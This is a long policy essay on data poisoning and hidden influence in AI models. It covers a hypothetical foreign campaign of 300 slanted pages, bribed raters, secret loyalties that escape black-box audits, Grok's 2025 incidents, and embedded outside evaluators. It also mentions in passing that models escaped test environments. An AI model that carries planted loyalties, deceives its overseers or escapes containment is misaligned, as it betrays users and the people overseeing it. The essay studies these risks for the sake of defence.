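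Signatures are better at exposing tampering. The agencies advise organisations to sign the original dataset, have each person who changes it sign the change, and keep the history in a log that nobody can rewrite. This could expose an intruder who used a stolen password to add articles to the archive but did not have the signing key. The agencies give the same advice for human feedback used in training, so a developer could trace suspicious ratings to a particular worker. Common Crawl's permanent files, which frustrate publishers who want their work removed, have a similar benefit because they preserve evidence of what developers downloaded.

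A signed rating can still be dishonest, so rating firms also need to vet their workers. Firms can check identities, ask about conflicts of interest, mix in questions with known answers and have several people judge each answer. Suppose 2% of raters have taken the contractor's bribe. With one rater per answer, about 2% of the relevant judgements are corrupt. If three randomly chosen raters judge each answer and the majority decides, bribed raters control only about 0.12%, though the firm pays for three times as many ratings. This protection disappears if the firm gives the whole job to one small team and the contractor bribes that team.

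A developer can also ask a paid supplier for a warranty and the right to audit it. A rating firm could promise that it had vetted its workers, and let the developer inspect records of who rated what. A publisher could promise that no undisclosed client had paid for its articles. If the promise were false, the supplier would pay for new ratings or for finding the affected articles. A small firm couldn't afford to retrain a large model, so it would need insurance or a limit on what it owed. The developer has no such bargain with a free archive, whose terms already pass costs to its users.

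### What unpaid suppliers owe

Liability could shut down suppliers that many developers and researchers share. If Common Crawl's 18 staff had to review every page, each would have to check more than 110 million a month. If the archive faced claims for damages, it would probably have to close or charge for access. More than 12,000 research papers cite it, and many academics could not fall back on their own crawlers as large developers could.

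Screening would also give the archive a lot of power, because its decisions would affect every developer at once. To exclude the contractor, it would have to decide which accounts of a border dispute count as propaganda. Carlini and colleagues quote an earlier warning that filters are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences". The residents quoted in the contractor's articles may have real grievances, and a website they ran themselves could look much like the contractor's. If one developer wrongly excluded that website, other models could still learn from it, but the same mistake by the archive would affect as many developers as the contamination it was trying to prevent.

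Most people whose work ends up in training data bear even less responsibility. As Sheh and Geappen note, they may not have consented to its collection or know about it. Many publishers now object. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 of them, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, have opted out of Common Crawl. News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* calls for further measures to keep AI companies from using publishers' material already in the archive. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) reports that a second trade body sent a cease-and-desist letter in June.

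A publisher that has told crawlers to stay away has no duty to keep anyone's model accurate. Its departure could still make the ministry's problem worse, because if the archive loses edited news but keeps the contractor's site, the contractor's articles become a larger share of its material about the border.

### Protesters and paid optimisers

Some people want to go further than opting out. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes an online movement to make AI models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. This is outside influence, but how much blame the protesters deserve depends partly on where they put the material.

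A protester who alters only their own pages and uses robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away mainly affects developers that ignore the request. Developers have little reason to ignore it. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study that found almost no loss of general knowledge in models whose training data respected such opt-outs. Someone who posts false medical advice on an open page has a much weaker defence, because patients may rely on that advice, directly or through a chatbot.

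Generative engine optimisation firms, by contrast, promote their clients to chatbots for money, and Chinese authorities treat abuse of this business as a security problem. 新浪网's *你每天用的AI，可能被“投毒”了* (2026) ("The AI you use every day may have been 'poisoned'"), a July article based on material from China's Ministry of State Security, warns that hostile foreign forces could use such services to spread political rumours, and that false recommendations could lead people to buy substandard products. It calls for legal action to break up the "AI poisoning" business and tells AI operators to check where their data comes from and keep it traceable. It describes no case against a particular firm, so it is better evidence of official policy than of enforcement.

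An optimisation firm knows who its client is and what the client asked for, information that is missing from the provenance record. A law could require these firms to record this information and to state on each page who paid for it. If the foreign state had hired a firm in the ministry's own country, investigators could have demanded the contract. They can't demand it from a contractor abroad unless that contractor's government cooperates.

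The archive should have to keep accurate records of what it collected and act on credible warnings. After the journalist's report, it could publish a list of the 300 pages so that developers could remove them from old downloads as well as new ones. It should not have to compensate the ministry, because it didn't choose the pages for training or sell a model. The NSA and its partners want certification to start with the people who compile datasets, but they too say that those who train models must ultimately deal with poisoning.

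Even a warning list costs money, and the archive gives its data away. All ten developers would benefit from the list, but each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

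## The case that government should answer

Economists would call the warning list a public good, because everyone can use it once it exists. Suppose finding and listing organised campaigns in web archives costs $3 million a year, and the list prevents 30% of each developer's $2 million expected loss. The list would then save each developer $600,000, or $6 million across all ten. That is twice its cost, but no developer would buy it alone. Governments often pay for public goods out of taxes, as they do for weather forecasts.

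Developers could also share the cost, so cost alone does not prove that the state has to act. Some already share security information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, though Banerjee and Aarne point out that it has no government members and lacks the legal protection rivals need before exchanging sensitive information.

Governments' access to intelligence is a better argument for making them answerable. In the 300-page case, the decisive evidence is the contract between the foreign state and its contractor. An intelligence service might find it in intercepted messages or bank records, while the developer has only 300 well-written articles. A government can also protest, impose sanctions or accuse the foreign state of unlawful intervention. That accusation might fail here, because the rule on intervention requires coercion. Articles of War's *Attacking Big Data*, a legal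 analysis of state data poisoning, argues that the intended outcome matters more than the corruption of the data itself, and 300 persuasive articles probably do not coerce anyone.

Foreign states also have growing reasons to try to influence AI models. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that because militaries rely on AI to analyse large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy, which could also affect civilian users. The US military already uses one such system, Maven, for tasks that include choosing targets. The contractor's campaign is a mild, peacetime version of the same idea.

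But governments know less than this argument suggests. A report from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, finds that Russian operators use grievances already circulating in the target country, which makes it harder to tell whether a campaign is Russian. It also finds no adequate method for estimating the effects of such campaigns, so the government can easily overestimate or underestimate them. The developer can measure the effect of the 300 pages by training a test model without them, but it can't see who paid for them. Someone has to combine the evidence about the pages' effect with the evidence about who was behind them.

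### Four jobs for the American government

Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommend four ways for the US government to protect model integrity.

The proposal would start with test attacks. Intelligence teams would try to break into developers' systems, and specialist security firms would try to poison models on isolated copies of the training equipment. The precedent is Eligible Receiver, a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only publicly available tools to simulate attacks on military networks and critical infrastructure. Its findings led to what became US Cyber Command. The new programme would begin with one or two volunteers and could become compulsory by the third year for developers with large federal contracts or critical-infrastructure status. The tests would show developers how well their defences hold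 up against a state, which few can find out for themselves.

The contractor's method, poisoning public pre-training data, is the one Banerjee and Aarne do not know how to test. Later training may remove the poison, so a realistic test has to run the whole training process. If the method worked on a real model and the developer could not undo it, the developer might have to start training again, at a cost that Banerjee and Aarne call financially catastrophic.

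In October 2026, after several companies' models escaped from test environments, CISA, the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI institute recommended independent testing and stronger controls. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the guidance as voluntary. Its purpose is to contain models, which is a different problem from preventing others from poisoning them with hostile material. An August proposal would make CISA the lead agency for protecting AI companies, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). The critical-infrastructure designation would also meet one of Banerjee and Aarne's conditions for compulsory tests.

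Their second recommendation is a set of voluntary security standards from NIST, with three levels adapted from work by the research organisation RAND. Each level assumes a better-resourced attacker:

| Level | Attacker | People | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Criminal hackers, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | About 10 | Up to $1 million |
| 2 | Many foreign intelligence agencies, in standard operations | About 100, for a year | Up to $10 million |
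| 3 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | About 1,000, for several years | Close to $1 billion |

The standards would cover records of where data came from, access to training systems, monitoring of insiders, and ways to prove to users which model and system prompt they are using. NIST would write Level 1 first and leave Level 3 until the technology exists. Developers and government buyers now lack a concrete target for model integrity, and the standards would give them one.

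The levels are better suited to break-ins than to the 300-page case. The contractor needs a few writers and a website, which is well within the Level 1 budget, and it never tries to enter the developer's systems. A developer could reach Level 3 and still train on all 300 pages, although its data records would help it find the pages later.

The institute that would help write these standards has been renamed twice. In June 2025, the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page, President Trump ordered the executive branch to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the institute is now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government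 contact for testing and research on commercial systems.

### Sharing warnings

The third recommendation would help most in the 300-page case. The Department of Homeland Security would set up an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, like those that banks and hospitals already have. Government agencies would tell developers about specific attackers and current operations, and developers would report incidents and early signs of campaigns. An intelligence service that knew about the contractor could then identify the contractor's website to developers before they began training the next model.

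The White House had asked for a similar centre in its AI Action Plan, but Banerjee and Aarne say that version would serve the industries that use AI and leave out the companies that build it. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that the centre was still in development in February 2026 and that officials did not want to duplicate private efforts. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that in July the White House announced a separate group in which AI developers and essential services would share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. That group includes developers, but the information they would share is about vulnerabilities, and the contractor did not exploit a flaw in anyone's software.

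A lack of legal protection is another obstacle. Competitors that share information about training data may worry about competition law, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that existing exemptions do not necessarily cover information about poisoning. Protection for other kinds of sharing has also weakened. The Department of Homeland Security dismantled its council for talks with industry in 2025. Its July 2026 replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the old council's liability protections, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", is due to lapse on 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). Even if Congress renews it, a list of 300 ordinary web pages may not count as an indicator.

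The last recommendation is for agencies such as DARPA and IARPA, which fund risky research for the military and the intelligence services, to each look for programme managers to work on detecting subverted models, securing training systems, or getting useful work from models that might be compromised. The detection work would build on TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoors. TrojAI's final report came out in 2026, so this would now mean funding a successor.

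### Working with models that may be poisoned

Hershkovitz is less confident in prevention. Writing for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, he advises officials who run government AI systems to assume that some poisoning will happen. They should be able to trace their data and judge how far to rely on it, and they need a plan for when it proves unreliable. He also recommends exercises that test people as well as models, by giving analysts plausible but unreliable output and observing how they use it.

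Doctoring one border briefing as a test would have shown whether anyone in the ministry checked it against other sources. As a complementary precaution, Banerjee and Aarne suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another. This protects against a break-in at one developer, but not against a slant that every model picked up from the same archive.

Hershkovitz warns that doubt also helps an adversary, because officials who stop trusting their tools make decisions more slowly. The ministry could limit the delay by requiring a second source only for subjects in which a foreign state has an obvious interest.

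He also describes a "deterrence deficit," meaning that a government cannot threaten consequences for an attack it has not detected. This is a serious problem with backdoors, but the slant in the 300-page case is visible to anyone who asks about the border. If some office had the job of asking, the government could expose the campaign and make the next one less attractive.

### Which office would ask?

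In the United States, several offices that tracked foreign propaganda closed or shrank in 2025. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation in April, and in August the director of national intelligence announced plans to fold the Foreign Malign Influence Center into other parts of the office. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, also stopped funding the centre that state election officials used to share warnings.

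In Britain, CREST counts at least six departments and agencies working on foreign information threats, with different responsibilities and different ideas of the problem. The EU divides the work between its own bodies and 27 national governments. In November 2025, the European Commission announced a European Centre for Democratic Resilience to improve coordination.

| | Security of systems | AI models | Foreign influence in public content | Elections |
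|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA and NSA | CAISSI | Intelligence agencies, after the 2025 closures | State and local election offices |
| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre | AI Security Institute | At least six departments and agencies | Electoral Commission |
| European Union | ENISA and national agencies | AI Office | European External Action Service and national units | National authorities |

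A cyber agency would examine the ministry's tool and find no intruder. A foreign-influence unit might find the contractor's website but would not normally question a model about it. Election bodies have no reason to act unless the border becomes a campaign issue. The AI institutes are best placed to find out what a model has learned. In 2025, CAISSI's predecessor showed that this was possible by comparing how often DeepSeek's models and American ones repeated Chinese government narratives. But it chose DeepSeek because the company is Chinese, and the 300 pages could just as easily be in an American model. None of these bodies has a standing duty to check widely used models for a foreign state's influence, regardless of who built them.

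The analyst Mark Ginsberg argues that defence has a similar gap in *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026), an opinion piece in Breaking Defense. He argues that the Pentagon pays for tools that detect fake images and video but does not test whether hostile training data has already influenced a model. Since December 2025, Congress has required the Pentagon to address poisoning in the AI it buys, but this purchasing rule does not settle who would run such a test or what questions it should include.

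The new White House task force could assign responsibility for protecting AI models from outside influence. President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its leaders have a useful combination of access to intelligence and experience policing companies. However, CISA has been absent from public discussion of the group, and some experts think this could hamper its work with the operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

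### Three doubts about relying on the state

Voluntary schemes may change very little. CISA published a playbook for sharing AI threat information in January 2025, but the centre meant to make such sharing permanent was still unfinished a year later. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS paper on AI alignment and national security, explains that developers may not act unprompted because they are competing for market share and would struggle to justify moving scarce staff and computing power to a problem that may never arise. Government buyers could change those incentives, but only if they insist that developers protect their models. CNAS notes that the Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment.

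Secrecy is harder to fix. Banerjee and Aarne want the results of test attacks classified, with anonymised lessons for the participating companies. Their sharing centre would include five AI developers, four cloud companies and four government agencies, but no ordinary deployers, so a ministry abroad would get a warning only if a member passed it on. Agencies that poison other countries' models may also not want to publish the best ways to detect poisoning. Articles of War's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* assumes that the United States may covertly degrade its adversaries' AI.

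A warning need not reveal much, though. The ministry could act on "Check this model's answers about the border district against another source" without learning the contractor's name or how anyone found out.

The third doubt is about free speech, since a government that tells developers which websites are propaganda may come to police opinion. At the FDD event *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), the law professor Jamil Jaffer predicted that critics would call the removal of such sites "gerrymandering the model". Joseph Bodnar, who studies Russian influence operations, replied that companies could label the sites or rank them lower without deleting them. Both methods work well for pages that a chatbot fetches and cites. In training, a developer can give a site less weight, but a label will not appear beside the answers the site influences. Someone also has to decide which sites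 to label or rank lower, which is much easier for a known Russian network than for a local history society that happens to agree with a foreign state.

### When should a developer have to report?

A reporting duty would avoid some of these problems, because developers would send the government evidence and it would not have to pick out websites itself. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force has told AI companies to report incidents. EconoTimes reports that in November its members discussed national standards for reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, but had not adopted a rule. A rule limited to break-ins and physical harm, like the existing incident definitions, would not cover the contractor.

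The threshold for reporting is hard to set. Developers routinely throw out spam, so if ten developers each rejected 2,000 sites a year on suspicion of manipulation and had to report them all, the government would receive 20,000 reports, mostly about advertising. If they had to report only proven state campaigns, it would receive almost none, because a developer can rarely prove who paid for a campaign.

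A two-step duty would fall between these extremes. A developer would have to run a test once it had specific grounds to think that a model still on sale had been trained on material someone had organised to change models' answers. The duty to test would begin when the engineer worked out what the contractor's site was for. The developer would have to report only if the test showed a change in the model's answers.

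The test can produce false alarms by chance. In the 300-page case, the old model called the district disputed in nine briefings out of ten, and the new one favoured the foreign state in six. Suppose the old model's tenth briefing also favoured that state. Randomly shuffling the 20 briefings between the two models would then produce a gap at least that wide, in the same direction, about 3% of the time. A developer that ran similar comparisons on 100 topics could expect about three false alarms. Requiring the gap to appear again in a second set of ten briefings would reduce the expected number to about 0.1.

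The report could go to an AI institute or regulator within 15 days, the deadline California already uses for critical safety incidents. Deployers should receive a shorter notice at the same time, giving the model, the subject, the direction of the slant and the expected correction date. The government should receive the publisher's name only if there is specific evidence that a foreign state is involved. Otherwise officials would gradually build a file on lawful campaigners, such as the group that opposes a pipeline.

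Penalties should apply to developers that fail to test or report. A developer that could be fined just because its model was poisoned would have a good reason not to look for poisoning.

### What the two governments have to explain

If the ministry bought its model from a developer abroad, two governments share responsibility. The developer's government never required the developer to test for the slant or warn its customers. The ministry's own government let officials use AI on a border dispute without assigning any office to check whether the model favoured the other side. Parliament should hear from both the minister responsible for that decision and the one who relied on the briefings.

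The intelligence service's accountability depends on what it knew. If it saw the contract and told nobody, it failed at the one task no company could have done. If it had never heard of the contractor, it should still explain whether it was looking for such campaigns, since foreign states had run them before.

Neither government should have to pay compensation in this case. Neither chose the training data or sold the model, and a payment from the ministry's government would only move public money from one department to another. The developer would still have to correct the model, because neither government can repair the weights.

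The ministry's government should have the power to demand that correction, but not to dictate what the corrected model says about the border. The government is a party to the dispute and might be happy with a model biased in its favor.

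## When the developer or the government is the source of the influence

Parties other than the ministry's government might also want a biased model. A developer has products to promote, its owner may have political causes, and a large customer may want the model to describe its policies favorably. If only one of these parties checks a model, users have to take its word that the model is not biased in its favor. Some researchers and policy analysts therefore hold that no party with an interest in a model's leanings should be the only one to vouch for it.

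This view needs a definition of improper influence, which the other views could take for granted. Defining it as influence that neither the developer nor the deployer authorised works well enough for the contractor, but it also implies that a developer can never improperly influence its own model.

### Five tests and five cases

Consider five ways of changing how models describe the border district:

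- A volunteer corrects an encyclopedia's article about the district, using good sources, partly because AI models learn from it.
- A lobby group publishes one-sided articles under its own name and hopes that models will pick them up.
- A paid rater follows a hidden brief to mark down answers that criticise the foreign state.
- The developer's chief executive, who owns a mine in the district, privately orders engineers to make the model favour the foreign state's claim.
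- A government passes a public law that requires every model on its market to call the district its own territory.

Few people would object to the volunteer, and most would tolerate a lobby group that signs its work. The rater and the chief executive clearly did something wrong. The law is more contentious, but a useful test should at least not approve it automatically. In the table, an asterisk marks a wrong answer.

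| Influence is improper if... | Volunteer | Lobby group | Rater | Chief executive | Public law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the source lacks authority | Improper* | Improper* | Improper | Acceptable* | Acceptable* |
| the source hides it | Improper* | Acceptable | Improper | Improper | Acceptable* |
| it deceives someone | Acceptable | Acceptable | Improper | Acceptable* | Acceptable* |
| the source intends harm | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable* | Acceptable* | Acceptable* |
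| it changes what users believe | Improper* | Improper* | Acceptable* | Improper | Improper |

Lack of authority is a poor test of improper influence. It would wrongly flag the volunteer, whom no developer asked to edit the article, and wrongly clear the chief executive, who has all the authority the company can give. A test for deception would flag the rater, who pretends to apply the official policy, but not a chief executive who sincerely believes the foreign state's claim and never promised customers a neutral model. A test for intent to harm would flag almost no one, because the rater wants money and governments usually believe, or at least claim, that they are protecting people.

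If influence is judged by its effect, a good encyclopedia article could count as improper because it influences many models, while a dishonest rater would not if two honest colleagues outvoted them. The border law would count as improper under this test, but so would a law requiring chatbots to give suicidal users a helpline number.

The secrecy and deception tests produce the fewest errors, with two each. The secrecy test wrongly flags the volunteer, because many encyclopedia editors use pseudonyms and never mention AI, and it approves any law that a government publishes. It also doesn't specify who has to know. The lobby group's name is on its website but probably not in the model's answer, so an official reading a briefing may know no more about the source than if the contractor had written it.

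Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, propose a two-part test for misuse of the methods developers use to shape models. Using these methods is misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decision nor challenge it. The border law could count as misuse under the first part if it stops people from learning that anyone disputes the territory. The chief executive's actions count as misuse under the second part, and the volunteer's don't under either.

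Someone still has to apply the test. Ball and Hackemann concede that societies disagree about the limits of free speech, and that researchers' judgements depend on their backgrounds. A chief executive or a minister would be a poor choice to judge their own influence on a model.

### Grok and xAI's explanations

Two incidents in 2025 involved Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic, and that this broke company policy. The company did not name the person. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

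Ball and Hackemann instead cite the same claims as an example of xAI deliberately adjusting Grok to promote Musk's political agenda, and note that he had publicly announced plans to "fix" answers he disagreed with. Under the authority test, a rogue employee would have tampered with the model, while an owner would have been exercising a right to change it, even though users saw the same replies in both cases.

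In July, users noticed that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions of its own, but that xAI had built it, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. The company called this unintended and changed the system prompt. If the explanation is right, nobody ordered the behaviour, so there is no one to whom the tests of authority, honesty and intentions could apply. Musk's views could still have affected the answers much as an order from him would have.

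Both explanations may be true, but they came from a company whose owner stood to gain from the behaviour. Publishing the system prompts lets outsiders look for suspicious instructions, but it doesn't reveal what the model learned in training or who chose that training.

### When a government publishes its preferences

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking", which means they give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideologically neutral", which means they do not manipulate answers in favour of doctrines such as diversity, equity and inclusion. The stated reason is that ideological agendas make models less accurate. One of its examples is a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures.

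The order accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. It also allows developers to build in partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily find them, so it comes close to prohibiting only hidden ones.

In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the two principles into contracts. Agencies must obtain, at a minimum, the vendor's acceptable-use policy, documentation about the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They should avoid demanding sensitive technical details such as the weights. If a vendor does not comply, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model.

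A vendor can check its model against these documents, but the customer decides what counts as neutral, and the order's main example of bias comes from one side of American politics. Ball and Hackemann treat the administration's demands as political pressure on technology companies. A developer that sells much the same model to agencies and the public has a reason to adjust it for everyone.

China's rules go much further. Its Provisional Administrative Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require AI-generated content to follow "socialist core values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the nation's image. The government says the rules are meant to encourage the technology's healthy development, protect national security and the public interest, and safeguard citizens' rights.

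According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre.

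A company can comply with the American order by selling a different model to agencies, while the Chinese rules cover services offered to the public. The Chinese rules are public inside China, but they can also affect foreign models without the developers knowing, in much the same way as the contractor's 300 pages. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and attribute this to state control of the text available for training.

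### Secret loyalties

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) calls the hidden beneficiary of a secret loyalty the "principal". The principal could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. A chief executive who wants to favour a mine, for example, is unlikely to announce it.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the paper, explains that such loyalties vary in when they operate and what the model does. A loyalty may operate only on a single hidden trigger, or the model may constantly look for ways to help the principal. The model may take one fixed action or do anything it judges useful. With a narrow loyalty, the chief executive's model might omit pollution reports about the mine when a certain ministry asks. With a broad one, it might help the chief executive in any conversation about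 mining, tax or the press.

Kwon and colleagues argue that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a company writes down. Secret loyalties are designed to escape all three, so researchers need technical methods to find them. Kwon and colleagues think detection is feasible because a secretly loyal model has a specific beneficiary, unlike a model that picks up bad goals by accident. An auditor who suspects that a model favors the chief executive can ask it identical questions about the chief executive's mine and a competitor's, then compare the answers.

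Their paper is a call for research, and its real-world evidence is thinner than its experimental evidence. They cite a deployed model that consulted one person's views, which fits Grok 4. But Grok made its searches where users could see them, and xAI denied intending them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), an experimental study, trained narrow loyalties into models of three sizes. Auditors without access to the models' internals missed most of these loyalties, although knowing the principal helped. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples.

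An auditor therefore needs the data, but in the chief executive's case, the company under suspicion holds it. Kwon and colleagues recommend that developers verify and limit everyone's access to training systems, including executives'. The chief executive would then need help from more people, any of whom might refuse or report the order.

### Who would look for loyalty to the executive?

American agencies have good reasons to check whether a model is loyal to China or to its developer, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the president or to their own leaders. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, makes this point about the executive branch, which contains every public body now able to evaluate the most capable models.

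The same branch has a lot of power over developers. It grants or withholds export licences for chips, enforces competition law and buys AI. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four leading developers, each worth up to $200 million. FAI argues that officials would not have to ask for a favourable model, because companies learn to anticipate what a regulator wants. It adds that the access an agency needs to verify a model could also help the agency shape the model's behaviour.

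In their commentary, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman point to the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts it considered misinformation. A federal appeals court ruled that this was unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. The commentary includes no case of an administration asking for a secret loyalty. Its argument is about incentives and would apply to a president of either party.

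The commentary proposes that Congress set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, with legal authority to test both the models that government uses and their commercial versions. The evaluator would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. One version of the commentary suggests putting it in the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, or in a new body with similar protections. The other suggests an existing congressional agency or a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. In the meantime, independent researchers could test the commercial models that congressional offices already use.

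Developers might welcome this, because a company under pressure to insert a loyalty could truthfully reply that auditors would probably find it.

Congress has its own interests, so a majority from the president's party might not investigate thoroughly, and legislators might prefer a model that flatters them. But the proposal can work without a neutral legislature, provided that Congress's interests differ enough from the executive's that the two are unlikely to hide the same slant. Access is a bigger worry, because the commentary describes an experiment in which auditors uncovered a planted goal only if they had the model's weights and training data. A law that only authorises "testing" might not give the new evaluator access to either.

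The ministry's country could have its parliament's audit office do a similar job, checking the corrected briefing tool for a slant towards the country's own government as well as the foreign one.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Some outside evaluators already have more access than the public. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR. Anthropic says it doesn't publish the information available through this access because some of it could help malicious actors and some, including details of training, is commercially sensitive.

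METR sent six people to Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from the company. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Anthropic's terms for outside reviews of its risk reports have improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions. Two weeks later, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but also let METR disclose whether Anthropic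 had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on what was missing.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Apollo Research is examining whether models covertly work against their developer. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The table compares the three arrangements whose published terms are clearest.

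| Assessor | Access to training data | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Training pipelines and processes, according to the chief executive's pledge | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | "Relevant" training data | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; anything learned from staff needs its confirmation or independent proof |
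| Transluce at OpenAI | Transcripts of training runs, but no general access to the data | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that OpenAI is not allowed to request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Such a right lets an evaluator warn readers that something is missing, even though they won't learn what the company withheld.

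Publication can also be delayed. OpenAI's terms provide for "responsible disclosure periods", and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit. But with a slant like the one in the border briefings, the ministry would keep relying on the tool during the delay, so customers should get a private warning when it begins.

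Assessors still have much less access than employees, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complains that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. These limits matter a great deal when the chief executive is the source of the influence, because a private order is more likely to turn up in messages or conversations than in a test of the model.

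The assessments mainly look for models that deceive people or escape control on their own initiative, and for monitoring systems that fail to detect this behavior. Apollo might come across doctored training examples, but nobody has asked it to find out whether an executive, a government or a contractor tried to slant the model.

Evaluators' independence is another concern. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's own admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

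Money creates a similar dependence. Anthropic's criteria include financial independence from the company under evaluation, yet Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. The company also notes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

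Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing and workspace. OpenAI still decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Sending them there is a useful safeguard against a rogue executive, as long as the committee is willing to act.

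### What auditors compare a model with

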